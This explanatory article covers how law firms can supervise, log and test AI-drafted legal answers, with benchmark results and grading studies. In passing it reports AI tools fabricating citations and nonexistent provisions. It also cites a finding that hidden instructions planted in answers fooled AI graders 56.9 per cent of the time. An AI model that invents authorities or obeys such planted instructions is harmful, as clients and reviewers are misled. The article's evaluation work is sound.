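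That last result matters for anyone who corrects an answer after review. A lawyer who asks a tool to polish a sound analysis she has written may need to compare the two versions line by line. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have affected the revisions (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). He advised limiting AI use in those conditions, which are common the night before a filing.

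How a tool presents its output also affects the review. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no help. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs the reader to the original words, as the Default Assistant's quotations do.

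Seeing errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). These habits were self-reported, and students who were already careful may simply find more fabrications. Still, it would take a firm little effort to show its reviewers real mistakes from the tools they use.

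### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The "verification-value paradox" that Williams mentions comes from Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that checking AI output often uses up the time AI saves because AI models have no connection to reality and do not show how they reach an answer, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and adds that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients.

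The time part of the argument fits in one line:

time saved = *H* − (*A* + *V*)

*H* is the time the task takes by hand, *A* is the time it takes to get the AI answer, and *V* is the time spent checking and correcting it. If *V* equals *H* − *A*, the lawyer saves no time.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply in the Canadian online magazine Slaw, objects that a tool's value differs by task, so one that is useless for research may still help with other parts of a file. It adds that lawyers have always verified the work of juniors and experts, that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes.

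The point about existing duties is partly right. A lawyer who researches by hand reads her cases as she chooses them, so *H* already includes that reading, and only the extra work counts against the AI. But a commenter on the reply notes that a lawyer can also lose a lot of time hunting for a case that does not exist, and that she has to look for what the tool omitted. Slaw also claims that many litigators do not read the cases they rely on. If so, reading them adds work for those litigators, even though it was always their duty.

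Under graded review, the time AI saves depends on the task. Suppose a meeting summary takes 40 minutes to write by hand, or 5 minutes with AI plus a 5-minute spot check. A research question takes 240 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to get the answer, 240 to research the question independently and 10 to compare the two. In a week with ten summaries and two research questions, the lawyer saves 300 minutes on the summaries and loses 40 on the research, for a net saving of 260 minutes. If the firm instead made her check each summary against the recording for 40 minutes, she would lose 50 minutes on the summaries as well, and the week's tasks would take 90 minutes longer with AI than by hand.

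Yuvaraj is right about time at the level of independent research, because the lawyer does all the work she would have done without AI. The tool gives her a second opinion, which may be worth having if it finds a case she missed.

There is also some evidence about *V*. The Default Assistant students were more accurate and also faster, even counting the time spent checking. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out, as it was for a quotation from a debt file. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks, found that a legal research tool and a reasoning model each significantly improved the quality of the work. Neither study shows what happens when a practising lawyer has to search for missing authority.

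To settle the argument for a particular firm, someone would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to lawyers with and without AI, and record the time they spend prompting, checking and correcting for each question type and supervision level. An independent expert would also have to count the remaining errors, including omissions, because otherwise a spot check would look efficient even if it missed many of them.

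### Reviewers who learned to draft with AI

All four procedures depend on the reviewer's ability to recognise a bad answer. On 29 September 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, questioned whether future lawyers will have that ability. In the case, *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a man representing himself had sued for copyright infringement and lost. But Duane Morris reports that the judge asked the winning side's lead counsel whether unchecked AI use explained some quotations and a citation in a brief.

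After counsel replied, the judge imposed no sanction and said he hoped the lawyer mainly responsible would not face punishment. He called the episode a "wakeup call". Lead counsel who use AI must confirm that somebody has double-checked every citation, quotation and legal proposition. He also warned clients against insisting on AI-written briefs just to save money, since relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development. He suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. These remarks on training are advisory.

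Duane Morris describes the problem as circular. Firms rely on human reviewers to catch convincing errors, but drafting with AI removes the work that would have taught those reviewers to recognise such errors. Errors of omission are affected most, because noticing that a leading case is missing takes familiarity with the field, whereas a junior can learn to look up a citation in a day.

There is little evidence on the long-term effect. In the Minnesota experiment, students who had used AI to synthesise the materials later wrote a better analysis without it, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment covered only one short sequence of tasks. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood the material when they had learned the least.

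A protocol can address part of this without banning AI drafts. The firm could give the independent research on some questions to a junior lawyer, who works through the authorities before seeing the AI answer. A senior lawyer then compares the junior's research with the AI answer and explains what each missed. This gives the client the review the level requires while giving the junior practice. It works only if the senior lawyer does the comparison, because a beginner is least able to tell that her own search was incomplete.

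### What to record

A record lets a second lawyer see what the first one did, and it shows which parts of an answer still need work. The wage claim might produce this one:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How long does the client have to sue in California for overtime due on 15 March 2024? |
| Level and reason | Independent research, because the harm is high and the evidence for any single period is limited |
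| Sources checked | Current limitation statutes on the state's website; *Cortez v. Purolator*, read in full and run through a citator |
| Sources not checked | Unpublished trial court rulings, because the firm has no access to them |
| Changes | Replaced "three years" with a list of possible claims; added the four-year route; kept 15 March 2027 as the latest safe date |
| Reviewer and release | Name of the lawyer who researched the question, name of the lawyer who released the answer, and both dates |

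The field for unchecked sources is easy to leave out and probably the most useful. Without it, a colleague will assume that the review covered everything. Diaz's *Checklists and Workflows for AI-Assisted Legal Research*, from the University of Wisconsin, includes it. The checklist divides the work into four steps: plan, prompt, verify and document. The eight items in the last step include the tool and its version, the prompts, the main output, which sources the researcher verified and how, and which sources the researcher did not verify and why. Diaz also tells researchers to look for contrary or controlling authority that the tool never mentioned, and to plan more checking if they know little about the subject. Her list does not include a supervision level or the name of whoever released the answer, so a firm would have to add both.

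Software could create much of the record automatically. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) proposes a technical format for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The IETF's page for the draft lists the company AILEX as its author and marks it as an expired individual submission, so it is not an adopted standard.

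Under the proposal, the system logs every request to the AI and its outcome. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without being noticed. The number of requests must equal the combined number of answers, refusals and errors, which makes it hard to hide an embarrassing output. To protect confidential material, the log can hold fingerprints of the prompts and answers instead of the text. When a lawyer reviews an output, the system records in a separate entry whether she approved, modified or rejected it.

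When someone tries to export an answer that no lawyer has reviewed, the system can be set to count it, show a warning, block only high-risk documents, or block everything. By default, the high-risk setting covers court filings, settlement papers, client opinions and contracts. A lawyer can override the block by giving a reason, which the system logs. Firms should switch off the override for court filings, because no reason would excuse a lawyer from checking the citations.

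Yamakawa also proposes flagging any approval that comes less than 10 seconds after the AI produced its answer. That would catch a lawyer who immediately approves a long brief, but not one who leaves it overnight and approves it in the morning without opening it, because the clock starts when the AI produces the output rather than when the lawyer begins reading. The draft concedes that no technical mechanism can guarantee the depth of a lawyer's review. A note of which sources the lawyer opened and what she changed is better evidence, because a colleague can check the changes against those sources.

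## Testing whether the protocol works

A complete record shows which sources a lawyer opened and when she released the answer, but not whether she would have noticed an error or whether the previous answer needed more than a spot check. To find that out, a firm has to run the protocol on answers with known errors.

The firm needs separate tests of whether the AI tool answers correctly, whether the protocol assigns the right supervision level, and whether reviewers catch errors before anyone uses the answer. In the California wage claim, the protocol assigned the right level, but a lawyer who read the AI answer first could still have missed an authority. A firm that counted only the bad advice that reached clients might replace the tool when the problem was that its lawyers read the AI answer first.

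### Frequency, severity and detectability

Williams takes three measures from risk analysis: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. They correspond to *p*, *L* and *d* in the earlier cost test for review. Testing the tool gives a reliable estimate of *p*, and testing its reviewers gives *d*. *L* depends on what the client stands to lose.

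Williams found that New York's rules, bar reports and training materials repeatedly call for such figures. One course tells lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a bar report tells legal aid organisations to define their own measures of success, including error rates. Hardly anyone has this evidence, so institutions supply what they can instead, such as written policies, training and specialists to consult. For example, the New York courts' technology division approves AI tools for court staff, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task. Policies are easy to audit, but Williams thinks they also create "the illusion of diligence".

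A supervision protocol is also a procedure, so the same criticism applies to it until somebody tests it.

Williams finds one exception, in discovery. For over a decade, courts have accepted software that picks out relevant documents, because researchers could measure how well it worked. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A drafted brief has none of these properties. But assigning supervision levels is more like sorting documents than drafting, because there are only four possible results, lawyers can label a sample, and a firm can decide what rate of under-supervision it will tolerate. The protocol's decisions may therefore be easier to measure than the quality of the answers.

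### Setting up the test

The firm could start with a few hundred answers from finished matters, each with its question, sources and intended use, and divide them at random into two sets. The people who write the protocol can use the first set to adjust their rules, but they should not see the second set until the rules are final.

Lawyers then research every question in full, whatever level the protocol assigned, and record which answers were wrong and how much harm each error could have done. The firm can run the same test on current work if the protocol assigns levels in the background while lawyers review everything as thoroughly as they would without it.

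Before anyone sees those results, three other lawyers each decide which level every answer needed, without seeing the protocol's choice or each other's. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and software grade legal answers, cites research showing that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. The three lawyers should also not know whether the answer turned out to be right, because even a correct answer may have needed checking, as when a tool guesses an appeal deadline correctly.

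The firm then measures how far the three agree. Suppose two of them sort 100 answers into those that need only a spot check and those that need more, and they agree on 80. If each put 70 answers in the first group, chance alone would produce agreement on about 58 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With four levels, weighted kappa can penalise a two-level disagreement more than a one-level disagreement.

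A panel gives a more consistent standard than a single senior partner. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's marks and 0.96 for the average of all 17, where 1 is perfect. If a firm's panel still disagrees on many answers, the definitions of the levels are probably too vague, and the firm should rewrite them before it tests anything else.

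To test the gap check, a tester takes complete questions and removes one decisive item from each, which should raise the level. She might delete the signing date or the state where the client works from the non-compete question, or hide Minnesota's 2023 ban from the tool's database. The model may have learned about the ban in training, so she has to confirm that the new answer omits it. In other copies, she removes something harmless, such as the date the client emailed the lawyer, and the level should stay the same.

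Suppose the level rises after 42 of 50 decisive removals and 6 of 50 harmless ones. The protocol has then caught 84 per cent of the gaps and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the harmless cases. The firm needs both figures, as in the Colorado benefits study.

To test its reviewers, the firm plants errors in otherwise sound answers by inventing citations, misstating holdings and removing controlling cases. It mixes these answers with untouched ones and gives them to reviewers at each level. It should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error, since a high rate for invented citations could hide a very low one for omissions. Most of the answers should be sound, or the reviewers will become more alert than usual. Large exam programmes similarly slip in scripts with known marks to check whether an examiner has become stricter or more lenient.

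Without planted errors, a firm may misread its own statistics because, as Williams points out, reviewers who accept most output at first sight may have a reliable tool or may be lenient. The planted errors must stay in copies of finished files, because an invented case that gets from an exercise into real work is as dangerous as one from a chatbot.

### Comparing the protocol with simpler rules

A protocol can catch many errors simply because it sends a lot of work to lawyers. To see whether its grades add anything, the firm should compare it with random escalation at the same rate and with sorting by question type alone. The firm should also compare the protocol with a full review of all output.

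Suppose 20 of 200 answers contain a serious error and a lawyer's full check catches 80 per cent of the errors in the answers she receives. To keep the example simple, assume that spot checks catch none.

| Method | Answers fully checked | Wrong answers among them | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protocol | 60 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Question type alone | 60 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
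| Random escalation | 60 | 6 | About 5 | About 15 |
| Full review | 200 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Here the evidence grades and the gap check are worth having because together they catch four more errors than the question type alone. If the first two rows had been equal, the firm could have dropped the grades and the gap check. Full review still misses four errors, so better sorting alone cannot reduce the number missed below four. Under full review, reviewers have more than three times as many answers to check and may tire and catch a smaller share of errors, so the firm should measure that catch rate separately.

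### Reading the assigned levels

The next table compares the levels a protocol might assign to 100 answers with the levels the panel thought they needed.

| Assigned level | Needed spot check | Needed source check | Needed research | Needed "no use" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | **40** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| Check of every source | 8 | **20** | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| Independent research | 1 | 3 | **8** | 0 | 12 |
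| No use until a gap is filled | 1 | 1 | 0 | **8** | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 28 | 12 | 10 | 100 |

The bold figures add up to the 76 answers on which the protocol and the panel agreed. The 10 answers above the diagonal received too low a level of supervision, so the under-supervision rate is 10 per cent. The 14 below it received too high a level, so the over-supervision rate is 14 per cent. The protocol escalated 54 answers beyond a spot check, an escalation rate of 54 per cent.

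The 10 per cent figure makes the protocol look safer than it is, because half of the answers needed only a spot check and could not have been under-supervised. Of the 50 that needed more, the protocol assigned too little supervision to 10, or 20 per cent. A firm that mostly produces meeting summaries could report a very low overall rate while under-supervising a large share of its answers to difficult questions.

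These rates also treat all mistakes as equal. The answer that got a spot check but should not have been used at all may matter more than the other nine under-supervised answers combined. Someone should read every under-supervised answer and record the harm it could have done.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a firm tests 100 answers and finds no under-supervision at all. The true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a protocol that fails that often has roughly a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent cases without a failure. With no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

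1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A firm that wants to show a rate below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it has to plan for 473. The 300 must be answers that could have failed. In the example above, only half of the answers needed more than a spot check, so the firm would have to collect about 600. Thirty versions of the same ten questions do not count as 300 independent cases. To show a rate below 1 per cent for each of the six question types separately, the firm would need 300 cases per type.

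Testing the protocol takes a lot of attorney time. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its test questions took about four attorney-hours to write and review. At that pace, 300 questions would take 1,200 hours. Labelling existing answers should be quicker, but a small firm still couldn't do it alone. Williams argues for shared benchmarks and testing software that firms can run on their own confidential files. Several small firms could also pool their cases if they use the same protocol and define its levels the same way.

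### What legal benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks mainly test whether the tool answers correctly. Legal Research Bench, which Drozdov and colleagues built at the evaluation company Vals AI, has 413 open-ended questions on US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and about nine criteria for a correct answer to each. AI models can search the web and CourtListener for up to three hours per question. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations lead to the authorities it names.

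Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the first study, passing 42.9 per cent of the questions. It earned 85.4 per cent of the available marks, so many of its failed answers must have been largely right. Questions that required reconciling several authorities had an average pass rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the rest, which supports giving synthesis questions a higher starting level. The pass rate also ranged from 14.9 per cent in family law to 44.2 per cent in health law, a difference that sorting by question type would not capture.

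Newer models score higher. On 5 November 2026, the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 55.77 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5 with 55.29 per cent each. These figures match 116 and 115 correct answers out of 208, the size of the private test set, so the leader was probably one question ahead. The earlier figure of 42.9 per cent covers all 413 questions, so the comparison over time is approximate.

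The choice of score can make the same tool look reliable or unreliable. Vals AI also publishes results for a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, on which Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of individual criteria but met every criterion in only 27.1 per cent of tasks. These figures are compatible because a model that met each of 35 independent criteria 96.3 per cent of the time would meet all of them in about 27 per cent of attempts (0.963³⁵). A partner might approve spot checks after seeing only the first figure, but ban the tool after seeing only the second. Neither figure shows how serious the missed criteria were or whether a reviewer would have noticed them.

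Thomson Reuters has its own benchmark, CoCoBench, for its product CoCounsel Legal. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks. Using attorneys and realistic tasks is sensible, but Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company has an obvious interest in a good result. Even a perfect score on 50 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

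Independent comparisons of the largest research products are scarce. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt into Vals AI's October 2025 research study. vLex withdrew its product before publication, saying the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that CoCounsel took part in an earlier Vals AI report, but that report covered tasks such as extraction and summarisation and left research for later.

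Neither Legal Research Bench nor CoCoBench measures supervision. The participating attorneys grade the product, and nobody measures whether an ordinary reviewer doing a spot check or a source check would have caught the errors. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether AI agents ask for clarification or defer to a person when they should. Vals AI could get closer to measuring supervision by applying a protocol to its graded answers and checking whether the failed ones were assigned higher levels of supervision. Other researchers would find that difficult because the company keeps all but five of its questions private so that models cannot train on them.

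### Whether AI can do the grading

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. Drozdov and colleagues first checked their grader, GPT-5.4, against three attorneys on 341 criteria. It agreed with the attorneys' majority 87.4 per cent of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4 per cent of the time. Nagl points out that these figures are not directly comparable, because the model was compared with a majority and each attorney with another individual.

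The grader also wrongly passed 5.6 per cent of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0 per cent. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that scores 43 per cent from one that scores 13 per cent, but not to show that fewer than 1 per cent of a firm's answers are dangerous, because the grader's error rates are several times higher than 1 per cent.

In a more worrying Polish experiment, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025) had three AI models take the exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment and needed 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Claude cited provisions that do not exist, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal.

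Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the judgments using the committee's criteria. Nagl reports that it gave all three between 85 and 90 points. To reach 85, each judgment must have received at least 15 of the 30 points that GPT-4o's instructions allotted to the use of legal provisions, a category in which the committee had given every model zero. Three judgments are a tiny sample and GPT-4o is an old model, so a current grader might do better. But a supervision protocol has to catch fluent text that gets the law wrong, so a firm should test any grader on examples of such text before relying on it.

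In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, which also affects human graders. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the answers against expert criteria or chose the better of two. Rankings based on the lawyers' choices nearly matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Rankings based on scores had an average correlation of only 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long.

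Some of that advantage may come from a preference for length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66 per cent of the pairwise method's advantage over chance, though a more thorough answer may also be longer. GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the lawyers' judgments well. Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.375 for pairwise comparisons and 0.200 for scoring.

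The better of two answers may still be unsafe to use. The intended differences between answers were also in qualities such as depth, nuance and clear reasoning, not in whether a deadline was right. The result is therefore no reason to abandon yes-or-no checks on citations. A firm might still use the method with its expert panel to ask which of two answers needs more checking, but it would then have to set the boundaries between levels.

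Nagl concludes that current evidence supports using AI graders for benchmarks and practice feedback, but only as assistants to a human examiner where marks count. He recommends writing criteria for each task and testing the grader on answers with known outcomes. An empty answer should score near zero, and padding, invented authorities or hidden instructions to the grader should not raise the score. In one study he cites, hidden instructions succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time. He is writing about law exams and does not claim that the findings transfer to legal practice. A cautious firm could have an AI grader grade its test answers first, then have lawyers grade every high-harm answer and a random sample of those the grader passed.

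### Qualifying people and software together

Once a firm has these measurements, it has to choose a combination of tool and review. *READY or Not* sets out a method for doing so, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The firm defines what counts as success, sets a reliability target and lists the review policies it would accept. It then uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that meets the target:

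minimise *C*(π) subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*

Here π is a review policy, *C* is its expected cost, including the reviewers' time, *R* is the share of cases that people and software together get right, and *Y* is the target. The firm then freezes the chosen policy and tests it on new cases, because a firm that tries 20 thresholds on the same cases will probably find one that looks good by luck. If no policy meets the target, the firm needs a better tool, more thorough review or a lower target.

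Comparing AI tools by accuracy alone can hide differences in how much human review they need. The medical study behind the method covered 16 AI systems and 750 cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

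A law firm would need a much higher target than 76 per cent. Because *R* covers all cases, including those that people corrected, the firm should set a separate limit on selective risk, the error rate among answers that nobody escalates. The method also allows an extra limit on severe failures, which a firm could use for missed deadlines.

A firm can use saved answers to test a policy that only accepts or escalates finished answers. If the tool can also stop to ask a question, such as which state the client is in, the reply can change the rest of its work, so the firm has to run or simulate those cases again.

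Nobody appears to have published a field test of a complete protocol in legal practice. The legal experiments each cover one part, such as source checks in the Default Assistant study. A proper field test would randomly assign comparable matters to the protocol or to a firm's usual review. Outside lawyers would then have to redo the research for a sample of the released answers, because clients can't complain about omissions they don't know about.

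### When to test again

A test result applies only to the tool, the law and the kind of work that the firm tested. Williams lists changes in tools, law and test data as reasons to repeat an evaluation. For a supervision protocol, that could mean the following:

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model or changes its instructions | Error rates and confidence thresholds | The tool's answers and the assigned levels, then the reviewers if the new errors look different |
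| The database gains or loses sources | Retrieval, evidence grades and the gap check | Questions that depend on those sources, including versions with an authority removed |
| A legislature or court changes the law | The answers and the test's own answer key | The affected questions, after a lawyer has corrected the key |
| The firm enters a new state or practice area | Almost everything | New cases from that work |
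| Reviewers change or get less time | The share of errors they catch | Planted errors |

A tool can become wrong when the law changes, even if the tool stays the same. For example, after Minnesota's non-compete ban took effect, a test scored with an old answer key would still have marked the old rule correct for new clauses.

Vendors do not always announce changes, and Williams cites research showing that a model's performance can shift even while its name stays the same. A firm can run a small fixed set of questions every week and compare the results. Fifty questions will reveal a large drop in quality but not a rise in errors from 1 to 2 per cent, so the firm still needs a full test after a known change, even if the weekly check finds no differences. An AI grader needs checking too. In one study that Nagl cites, model updates changed graders' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000, enough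 to make an unchanged legal tool look much better or worse.

The firm also needs new cases whenever it changes the protocol in response to a failed test. Suppose the held-out set shows that the protocol gives too little review to questions involving two states, and the firm adds a rule for them. The new rule will probably do well on those cases because the firm wrote it with them in mind. The firm can add them to the set it uses for adjusting the rules, but only questions that the rule's writers have not seen can show whether it works.
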